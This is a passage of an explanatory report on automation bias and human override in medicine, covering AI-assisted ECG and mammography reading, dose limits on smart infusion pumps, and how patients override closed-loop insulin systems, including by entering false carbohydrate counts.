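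General experience may not reliably protect physicians against automation bias. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers nearly 160,000 ECGs, and physicians changed the computer's report on about 30% of them. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with over 36 years changed 28%. A higher rate of changes is not necessarily better, because some changes will have overridden correct reports.

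In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, the odds that the 196 physicians would misread atrial fibrillation were about 32 times as high when the automated interpretation was wrong. Some of that increase may be because blurred or unusual tracings mislead both people and software. Physicians who often read smartwatch ECGs had less than half the odds of error of those who did not, while years in practice made no difference.

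A wrong computer interpretation can also change the treatment a doctor recommends without changing the doctor's own reading of the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read a short account of a patient and then interpreted the same ECG. Some copies included a false computer report of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to part of the heart. The report had no significant effect on how the residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

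Radiology residents behaved similarly in a recent simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised a breast image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the treatment plan that fitted the estimate. Perhaps the residents trusted their own reading of the image but did not want to be responsible for doing nothing if the AI was right.

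### Learning from patients' outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop following a machine once their patients' results contradict it. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

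Recovery did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
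|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 68 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices helped hide the error. They gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with 14 of the other 30, which made the label seem right. To find the mistake, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated ones, who recovered equally often in both groups.

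That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whether or not they were treated. The physicians may have been counting patients who took the drug and got better, which would have been about 16 in one group and 8 in the other. They also left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the treated ones with. A doctor who nearly always follows a machine gets little evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

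Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. The physicians had only two options and no medical histories to consult, whereas doctors in practice know much more about their patients. Nobody was harmed if they chose badly. Vinas and colleagues also did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is sensible in most clinics.

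It is also unclear whether the AI had much to do with it. Every physician saw labels from the AI, so the experiments cannot show how they would have treated labels from another source. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who were not told that an AI had made the classification. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI also did not predict their behaviour. Telling physicians to be more sceptical of AI may therefore not help much.

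### The MASAI trial

Experiments with planted errors show what happens when the machine is wrong, but not whether patients do better overall. The Swedish MASAI trial addressed that question by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists still decided whom to recall.

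Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. The final results appeared in January 2026 and covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. Chance could explain the difference, as the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI passed narrowly. False positives were equally rare with and without AI. Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

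The last comparison depends heavily on how many cancers the screening found. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, counts finding the extra cancers as a benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, since harmless cancers also tend to be small. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

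The radiologists in MASAI may well have had automation bias. A low AI score suggested that a woman was healthy, and no second radiologist would look at her images. The trial was not designed to count cancers missed because of this bias. Even if there were many, the AI helped to find more cancers than were missed this way. The radiologists kept their authority over each recall, while the AI directed the scarce second readings to the women most likely to need them. This is a better use of an accurate but fallible machine than putting its marks on every film and leaving everything else unchanged.

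### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills that automation left them little chance to practise. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those from the three months after.

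Sánchez points out that the study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could have caused the fall. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's prompts, in which case their performance might recover quickly.

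Even if AI caused the whole six-percentage-point fall, it could still be worth using. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 points. With similar gains, a clinic that used AI in more than about 40% of its colonoscopies would detect adenomas in more patients than it would have if it had never adopted AI. The more lasting problem is that a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI will probably also find fewer of those that the AI misses.

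### Remedies

Telling doctors to form their own opinion before they see the machine's may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues were told to examine the films first, but the missing marks still seem to have influenced them. Software can enforce the order. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), a program hid its marks until the reader asked about a particular spot. Readers scored 0.62 on a measure of accuracy with this program and 0.57 without help, while ordinary prompts made no difference. However, readers will not ask about a tumour they haven't noticed, so this method gives up some of the software's ability to catch oversights.

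In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case that the AI scored above a threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. This design prevents the AI from biasing the first readings, although it may still sway the discussion. Because two radiologists must read every mammogram, the hospital gives up most of the time that MASAI saved.

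Showing the machine's confidence can help only if that confidence is lower when the machine is wrong. Doctors also have to use the figure well, and Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions. The machine's error rate for each diagnosis may be easier to use. In the Swedish ECG study, the computer was wrong in 7% of its reports of atrial fibrillation but 34% of its reports of atrial flutter. A note on the printout that about a third of flutter reports are wrong would give a doctor good reason to look again, and the manufacturer could add it without changing the algorithm.

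There is little evidence that training reduces automation bias. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Those given planted errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given none. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course reduced the errors' effect. It also did not test repeated practice at catching planted errors, with immediate correction after each one. The Vinas experiments suggest that the correction needs to be explicit, because physicians did not work out the AI's mistake from outcomes alone.

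For ECGs, Lindow and colleagues suggest a second check when a patient starts anticoagulants, because that is when a wrong diagnosis becomes dangerous. In Sweden, all these patients already go to a specialist service, which could have an expert reread the ECG. In the study, health-centre doctors asked a cardiologist about nine wrong diagnoses, and the cardiologist corrected all nine. The computers reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in only about 38 patients a week across the region, so one expert could probably check them all.

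## Hard and soft dose limits in infusion pumps

A hospital can set both hard and soft limits on the same infusion pump, whereas Airbus chose hard limits and Boeing chose soft ones. Most American hospitals now use "smart" pumps, which compare the dose a nurse enters with limits the hospital has chosen. The pumps record each warning and what the nurse did next, so there is far more data on these limits than on those in aircraft. Nurses can also choose a mode in which neither kind of limit applies.

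### One typing error

The limits are stored in a drug library, a list of drugs, strengths and permitted doses that the hospital loads onto its pumps. The nurse selects a care area, such as neonatal intensive care, then a drug, and enters the dose. The pump checks the dose against the limits for that drug in that area. One drug may have several entries. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) describes a Riyadh hospital where the sedative midazolam has separate entries for patients on a ventilator, those having a procedure and those with prolonged seizures.

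AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, uses insulin as an example. A rate of 20 units per hour is uncommonly high and may trigger a soft limit, while 200 units per hour should trigger a hard one. If a doctor orders 20 units per hour for a patient who needs that much and the nurse types an extra zero, the hard limit should catch the error.

| How the pump is set up | Nurse enters 20 | Nurse enters 200 by mistake |
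|---|---|---|
| Library with a soft limit only | Warning, which the nurse can confirm | Warning, which the nurse can confirm |
| Library with a soft and a hard limit | Warning, which the nurse can confirm | Pump will not start |
| Outside the library | Pump starts | Pump starts |

With only a soft limit, the pump warns about both 20 and 200. A nurse who expects a warning because the intended dose is high may confirm 200 without noticing the extra zero. A hard limit prevents this error by blocking 200 while still letting the nurse confirm 20.

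Outside the library, in what manufacturers call basic mode, the nurse enters a rate in millilitres per hour and the pump has no information about the drug. If the bag contains one unit of insulin per millilitre, the mistake is entered as 200 millilitres per hour, a normal rate for salt water. The patient would receive 100 units in half an hour, enough to lower blood sugar dangerously.

A hard limit on a pump therefore applies only while the pump is in its protected mode. On an Airbus, the computers usually trigger the switch out of protected mode, but on a pump the nurse does, and may do so simply because a drug name is missing.

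### Trials of smart pumps

The best-known early trial of the pumps' dose checks found no benefit. In *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps*, Rothschild and colleagues (2005) switched the checks on and off in alternating periods, covering 744 admissions for heart surgery. Staff made 2.03 serious medication errors per 100 days of pump use with the checks off and 2.41 with them on, a difference that chance could explain. Errors harmed patients 14 times with the checks off and 11 times with them on, too few to show whether the checks prevented injuries.

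Rothschild and colleagues attributed the result partly to how nurses used the pumps. The nurses bypassed the library about a quarter of the time and often overrode its warnings.

Another likely reason is that most harm from intravenous drugs does not begin with a dose outside the limits. In *Programmable Infusion Pumps in ICUs*, Nuckols, Bower and colleagues (2007) reviewed the records of 4,604 critically ill adults at two hospitals, before and after the hospitals bought smart pumps. The pumps' safety features addressed only 4% of the preventable harm. Overdoses contributed to 29% of cases, failure to watch for problems to 37%, and failure to act on them to 45%. Newer pumps check more than these did. Waterson and colleagues cite an estimate that dose-checking software can avert 28% of intravenous medication errors, though many of those errors would have done no harm.

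Neither study separated hard limits from soft ones. *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo, 2010) tested them separately on a simulated ward, where 24 nurses did tasks with planted errors using a traditional pump, a smart pump and a smart pump with a barcode reader. When the dose was above a hard limit, 38% of the nurses corrected it with the traditional pump, 75% with the smart pump and 79% with the barcode pump. When the dose was above only a soft limit, the type of pump made no significant difference. This small study suggests that a soft limit may add little to the care a nurse already takes. Even with the hard limit, about a quarter of the nurses did not correct the dose, presumably because they ran the infusion outside the drug library.

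Real hospitals have had similar results with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) compared 65,680 pump entries at five hospitals before and after the hospitals added upper hard limits.

| | Before hard limits | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that triggered an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
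| Alerts that were effective | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average dose increase beyond the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

Per 1,000 entries, effective alerts rose from about 11 to 15, while ineffective ones fell from about 36 to 25. Some of this improvement is automatic, because nurses cannot override a hard limit, so every hard stop is likely to count as effective. The fall in dose is more informative than the alert counts. The spread of doses also narrowed sharply, which suggests that the hard limits mainly removed extreme doses. But the study had no comparison group and did not report whether patients did better or whether any had needed the blocked doses.

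### Everyday alerts

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and the data cover only 2014 to 2020. On average, nurses used the drug library for 95.9% of infusions, and the pumps produced about 33 alerts per 100 of those infusions.

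| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 library infusions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Large change of rate in one step | 20.3 | 97.8% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible |

These override rates are higher than those for most drug alerts on a doctor's screen. Intensive care nurses adjust doses all day as a patient's condition changes, so most large rate changes are probably deliberate. But so many needless warnings are likely to cause alert fatigue.

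Hard limits made up less than a tenth of all alerts but accounted for 68% of those that led to reprogramming. That share is high partly because Souza and colleagues counted every hard stop as a "good catch". They could not tell whether the original entry would have harmed anyone, or what the nurse did afterwards.

Nurses did change or cancel the infusion after about one soft-limit alert in 16, or some 80,000 times. Confirming a dose takes only a few seconds, so a warning that is usually irrelevant may still be worth having if some of those 80,000 entries were dangerous. The rate-change alerts are harder to defend, because only about one in 46 led to any change.

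### Outside the library

Library use of 95.9% is unusually high. The institutions in the benchmark had joined a programme for analysing their pump data, so they may have been more careful than most. Waterson and colleagues found that the Riyadh hospital used its library for 74% of infusions. At a hospital described in American Nurse, a nursing journal, library use ranged from 59% to 73% across eight children's units, against a goal of 95%. Reasons for the shortfall included alert fatigue and drugs that were missing from the library or hard to find.

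Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied more than 370,000 infusion starts in a unit for very sick newborns. In each of the study's three years, 11% to 16% of infusions bypassed the pumps' drug library. Nurses told the researchers that the library included too few of the intravenous fluids the unit used. They bypassed it because it had no suitable entry, rather than to escape a limit.

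When using the drug library, nurses overrode 79% of alerts for doses above the soft maximum. Hard limits stopped 160 entries, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Of the 20 blocked entries the researchers examined, 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably raised the rate to prime the pump, or get the drug flowing, in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. Catching a real discrepancy three-quarters of the time is a good record for a hard limit, but even a correct block may not be final, because a nurse can cancel the infusion and restart it in basic mode.

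A fatal drug error at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows what can happen when a bypass becomes routine. In December 2017, the nurse RaDonda Vaught went to a dispensing cabinet for Versed, a sedative, and typed "VE". The cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam, so nothing suitable appeared. Vaught used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. According to NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*, Vaught passed at least five warnings, but she also testified that Murphey's care had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that the hospital was changing its records system, and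 that another former nurse testified staff could use overrides to get around delays. If nurses need an override to fetch a bag of fluids, they can no longer take its use as a sign that they are doing something unusual. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and gross neglect, according to Patient Safety Solutions, while the hospital received no punishment for the error. Cabinet makers have since added a setting that requires up to five letters in an override search, though not every hospital uses it.

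### Who sets the limits

Each hospital sets its own limits, usually through a group of pharmacists, doctors and nurses, who may have little evidence to work from. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen et al., 2022) describes a neonatal unit in Helsinki that set its limits by multiplying the highest usual dose of each drug in its own guidelines by 1.1, to leave room for rounding. The unit had to rely on those guidelines because doctors use most drugs for newborns in ways that regulators have not approved.

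The team then tested the limits by programming pumps with deliberate mistakes. Normal doses triggered no alerts, and all 32 tenfold errors triggered one. This is reassuring because such errors do occur in the unit. In one case someone had set norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, to run at 0.3 millilitres per hour instead of 0.03. But the limits caught only 38 of 64 twofold and fivefold errors. The limit for the painkiller fentanyl was 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so a baby who should receive 0.5 could receive four times that dose without an alert. A lower limit would catch that error but would also trigger alerts for babies who need higher doses.

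The Helsinki team used only soft limits because some patients in intensive care need more than the usual maximum. Data from Bogotá suggest that hard limits do block such doses. In *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026) counted 5,589 hard-limit blocks in a year at one hospital, or about 24 per 100 library infusions, nearly ten times the rate in the Baxter benchmark. Some blocks clearly stopped mistakes, such as an entry of 200 milligrams of midazolam per hour against a limit of 15. For norepinephrine, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked entries ranged from 0.9 to 280. An entry of 280 must be an error, but 0.9 could easily be a deliberate dose for a patient in severe shock.

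Narváez-Martínez and colleagues treat the blocks as errors prevented, which is probably too generous. A third of the hospital's infusions ran outside the library. Unfamiliarity may explain much of that, since it was the first year of use, but a nurse whose patient needs 0.9 has an obvious reason to switch to basic mode. The patient then receives a very high dose of a dangerous drug with no upper limit on the pump.

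Building the exception into the library beforehand is better. Doctors treat some overdoses of heart drugs with insulin at 0.5 to 1 unit per kilogram per hour, ten times the usual dose for a diabetic emergency (Utah Poison Control Center, 2021). An 80-kilogram patient would need 40 to 80 units per hour, which looks like a typing error. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2022) gave this treatment its own library entry so that nurses could stay in the protected mode. The ordinary insulin entry can then keep its tighter limits. Vanderbilt also introduced a concentrated insulin bag, which staff can order only with a toxicologist's approval.

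Even this adds a risk, because the concentrated bag holds 16 units per millilitre and the standard bag holds one. If a nurse hung the concentrated bag but selected the standard one on the pump, the patient would receive 16 times the intended dose, and every number on the screen would look correct.

No committee can foresee every exception, so libraries need constant revision. In the neonatal unit Melton and colleagues studied, a team reviewed the library every month and changed it four or five times a year. American Nurse (2021) recommends that hospitals regularly examine overrides and the share of infusions run outside the library. These records can show where a limit is wrong. In one month, one baby in the neonatal unit accounted for 75% of alerts, nearly all for two drugs, presumably because the baby needed more than the library's usual doses. Changes also have to reach the pumps. *The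 Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) lists delayed updates among the reasons nurses stop using the library.

*Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a paper by an expert panel, says that committees often set wide limits to reduce alarms. That leaves room for overdoses in ordinary patients. The paper suggests that AI could identify groups of patients who often need unusual doses, so that hospitals could widen the limits for them and narrow them for everyone else. This would help with cases like the baby's, but the paper presents it as a possible use of AI that has not been tested.

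### Errors within the limits

A dose can be within the limits and still be wrong, because the pump checks only whether it is plausible for the drug the nurse selected. A stand-alone pump cannot check that this is the right drug, that the line runs to the right patient, or that the patient's condition has not changed since the doctor wrote the order. In Helsinki, when the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs, the pumps gave an alert in only 24% of tests.

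People catch many of these errors themselves. In a year at the Riyadh hospital, nurses selected the wrong drug and then corrected it 10,017 times, or in about one library infusion in 100. The correction took an average of 27 seconds. Most mix-ups involved drugs whose names began alike, such as Versed and vecuronium. The pump helped only by displaying the name clearly, and its records cannot show the mix-ups that nobody noticed.

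Barcodes help nurses catch wrong-patient errors. On the simulated ward, nurses corrected such an error 88% of the time with the barcode pump, 58% with the ordinary smart pump and 46% with the traditional one. The barcode pump was not connected to the patient's record, so it could not detect the mismatch itself. Scanning the wristband probably helped by making the nurses look at the patient's identity.

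Hospitals can also connect the pump to the electronic record, which sends it the drug and rate so that nobody has to type them. This would prevent the extra zero in the insulin example. It would also prevent a nurse from giving a plausible dose that the doctor never ordered, unless the nurse changed the settings by hand. But it would not prevent errors in the order itself. Three of the six decimal-point errors that the Helsinki team traced occurred at the ordering stage, and a connected pump would have copied them. Dose limits are still useful on such a pump because they do not depend on the order being right.

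## Closed-loop insulin delivery

An automated insulin system calculates the dose itself, whereas a hospital infusion pump delivers the dose a nurse enters. The person who can override the insulin system is usually the patient.

Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much insulin can leave a person confused or unconscious within hours. Researchers mainly measure glucose control by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

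### Why the user announces meals

A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes. An algorithm combines the readings with the amount of insulin still active in the body, predicts future glucose levels, and raises or lowers the pump's background supply of insulin. Many systems also add correction doses when glucose is high. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review, explains that engineers call most of these systems hybrid because the user still has to request insulin for meals. Usually the user enters the grams of carbohydrate and the system calculates the dose.

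Users have to announce meals because the loop is slow. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags several minutes behind the blood, and insulin takes even longer to act. The iLet, a commercial system, assumes that insulin peaks in the blood 65 minutes after delivery, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by two diabetes associations. If an algorithm responds only when the sensor shows a rise, say 20 minutes into a meal, its insulin will peak almost an hour and a half after the first bite. By then, much of the sugar from a fast-absorbing meal is already in the blood.

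A bigger dose is a risky way to catch up, because the pump cannot take insulin back. If the dose was too large, the algorithm can only stop delivering more, and the patient has to eat sugar. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two algorithms with unannounced meals. Both gave too much insulin after a breakfast of fast-absorbing carbohydrates, though they could adjust to mixed meals. Exercise creates a similar risk, because it lowers glucose while insulin delivered an hour earlier is still working. Automated systems therefore work best overnight, when the patient is not eating or exercising, according to *Research gaps, challenges and opportunities in automated insulin delivery*.

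### Dividing authority with the patient

| System | What the user enters | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Carbohydrates, finger-stick readings | Can return to manual mode |
| Later hybrid systems | Carbohydrates | Correction doses or glucose targets, within bounds |
| iLet | Body weight, rough meal size | One of three glucose targets |
| User-built systems | Usually carbohydrates | Nearly every setting, and the code |

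The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system, in September 2016. Users had to prick a finger to calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*. The 670G returned to manual mode if it lacked reliable readings or had been delivering insulin at its maximum or minimum rate for too long. An Airbus also returns control to its pilots when its data are bad, but an airline pilot may never experience that, while 670G users dealt with it in daily life.

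Many people who start using closed-loop insulin systems stop. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that about half of the children and young adults in one study were still using the automatic mode after six months, and 30% had abandoned the system altogether. Berget reported in a conference abstract that 49% of young users stopped using the closed loop within 12 months. The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped after 12 months, and lists the main reasons as sensor alerts, the work of calibration and too many alarms. A Boston study found that nearly a fifth of first-time users stopped (Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019)). Most of these people seem to have tired of the work needed to keep the automation running, and few seem to have objected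 to the doses themselves.

Later hybrid systems reduced that work and gave users more control. For example, users of Tandem's Control-IQ can add their own correction doses, and users of the MiniMed 780G can choose among several glucose targets. More than 100,000 users of the 780G had their glucose in range an average of 72% of the time and below range 2% of the time, according to *Closed-loop therapy*.

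The iLet removes nearly all of these choices. It needs only the user's body weight to start, and the user describes a meal only as "usual for me", "more" or "less". The user can move the glucose target from 120 mg/dL to 110 or 130, but cannot change a dose or order an extra one. The user could still inject insulin separately, but the iLet would not account for that insulin in its calculations.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports a 13-week test of the iLet. The researchers randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. Time in range rose from 51% to 65% with the iLet and from 51% to 54% without it. These are large gains, especially as 30% of the comparison group already used a hybrid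 system. Two of the researchers were employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics, which makes the iLet.

The iLet group had ten episodes of low blood sugar severe enough that the person needed someone else's help, and the smaller comparison group had three. That is about 18 episodes per 100 people per year in the iLet group and 11 in the comparison group, but with so few episodes, chance could explain the difference.

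The iLet also narrowed the differences between its users. The standard deviation of their time in range fell from 19 percentage points to 9, while it barely changed in the comparison group. People who started with poor control gained the most. Roughly a quarter of the participants were probably already above 65%, the iLet's average, before the trial. Taking authority away from patients therefore seems to help most when they are struggling, and a very skilled patient may gain little or even do worse.

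Nineteen people stopped using the iLet before the trial ended. Two children had high glucose for long periods even though the algorithm was already giving the most insulin it allowed. Nobody could raise that limit, so doctors prescribed a separate long-acting insulin to get around it.

### Systems that patients build themselves

Some patients built their own systems instead of waiting for companies. The #WeAreNotWaiting community formed in 2013 and produced OpenAPS in 2015, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*. OpenAPS is free software that links a pump and a sensor into a closed loop. The smartphone apps AndroidAPS and Loop followed. Each patient sets up their own system, and no regulator approves it.

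*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the CREATE trial, which randomly assigned 97 people aged 7 to 70 to a version of AndroidAPS or to a pump and sensor without a closed loop. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with AndroidAPS and fell from 58% to 55% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. No one in either group had severe hypoglycemia. Lewis helped create OpenAPS.

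CREATE shows that the open-source algorithm works, but not that patients benefit from controlling it, because the comparison group did not use a closed loop. The iLet gives patients far less control, yet it raised time in range by 11 percentage points compared with a group that included some users of hybrid closed-loop systems. A competent algorithm may therefore matter more to average glucose than the number of settings the patient can change.

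Comparisons between user-built and commercial systems are weaker evidence. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a study of 68 people in which open-source users spent 78.5% of their time in range, compared with 68.2% for 670G users. But people who build their own system are unusually motivated, and the 670G was burdensome to use. People who build their own system also have to keep it working. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, connection problems made up 27% of the issues users reported.

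The FDA has since made it easier to approve an algorithm separately from the pump. In 2019 it created a category for "interoperable automated glycemic controllers", dosing algorithms that can work with compatible pumps and sensors from other companies. The maker must show that the algorithm doses safely, communicates reliably with the other devices and copes with a lost connection. In 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop under these rules, and the twiist pump now uses it. Patients can adjust this version's settings but can't rewrite its code. In principle, patients can now choose an algorithm without accepting one company's entire system, although in practice their choice depends on which combinations the companies support.

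In October 2026 the FDA cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. In a 13-week trial of 307 of these patients, time in range rose from 57% to 73% without any severe lows, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*.

### Carbohydrates nobody ate

Patients who want more insulin than the algorithm is giving sometimes enter a meal they haven't eaten, which they call "fake carbs". In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a 46-year-old AndroidAPS user said that changing several settings together had not worked. Instead, she changed the background insulin rate and, if that was not enough, added fake carbs so that "the Loop reacts a little more aggressively". She could already change nearly every setting, so giving patients more authority may not end the practice.

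Users of the 780G may also be entering carbohydrates they have not eaten. In *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, patients announced about 230 grams of carbohydrate a day to the pump after six months, but recorded only 184 in their food diaries. The two figures had not differed significantly before the patients switched to automatic mode. Some patients may instead have stopped recording snacks or become worse at estimating. Median time in range rose slightly, from 79% to 81%, so there is no sign of harm on average, but the patients who entered the most false carbohydrates could still have been harmed.

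Entering a meal that was not eaten can be more dangerous than taking a correction dose of the same size. The algorithm counts the insulin from a correction dose and can reduce later delivery. A false meal also makes it predict a rise in glucose that will not come, so it may keep delivering insulin when it should stop. If the algorithm learns from past meals, false entries may distort later doses as well. There is little direct evidence of how often false entries cause low blood glucose.

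False entries also hide the patient's disagreement with the algorithm. Hospital pump records show when a nurse runs the pump outside its drug library, but a false meal looks like a real one. A doctor reviewing the data may conclude that the patient eats too much, and the manufacturer may never learn that the algorithm gave too little insulin. A correction button with a sensible limit would be safer and would leave an accurate record.

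Patients do not always override well. In *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, some CREATE participants admitted to overriding the system when they doubted it, and later thought this had been counterproductive. *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* reports that participants checked the closed loop frequently for several weeks before they trusted it. One parent said beforehand that "it's delivering deadly insulin into my son, 24/7". Trust grew as users saw the algorithm respond faster than they could. Patients have an advantage over most operators because they can see the results of thousands of decisions before deciding how much to rely on the machine.

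### What only the patient knows

Meehl's professor with a broken leg was a rare exception that no formula would include. But several times a day, a patient with diabetes knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, such as that they are about to eat or go for a run, or may be coming down with an illness. One woman in the menstrual-cycle study needed much more insulin for at least a week before her period. The sensor shows such things only after they have begun to affect blood glucose.

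Designers can foresee most of these situations, so they can let patients enter the facts and leave the calculation to the algorithm. This is usually better than having patients choose the dose, although patients can get the facts wrong too. People overestimate 49% of meals with less than 30 grams of carbohydrate and underestimate 64% of those with 60 grams or more, according to research cited in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* describes a trial in which users accepted an app's carbohydrate estimate in only 19% of entries and entered a lower figure in 47%. They may have had information about the meal that the app lacked, or feared low blood sugar.

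A trial of MiniMed Vivera, a new algorithm that can work without meal announcements, gives a rough measure of how much the patient's knowledge helps. Bellini reports that twenty-four adults used it for three periods of three weeks each.

| Meal announcements | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Every meal | 82.3% |
| None | 73.8% |
| Whenever the user wished | 76.7% |

Announcing every meal added about two hours a day in the target glucose range. Very low glucose was equally rare in all three periods. The participants already had good glucose control, so the figures may differ for other people. Rough announcements can preserve part of the benefit. In a trial reported in *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, adolescents who picked one of three fixed meal sizes on the 780G spent 73.5% of their time in range, compared with 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrates.

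### Choosing worse control

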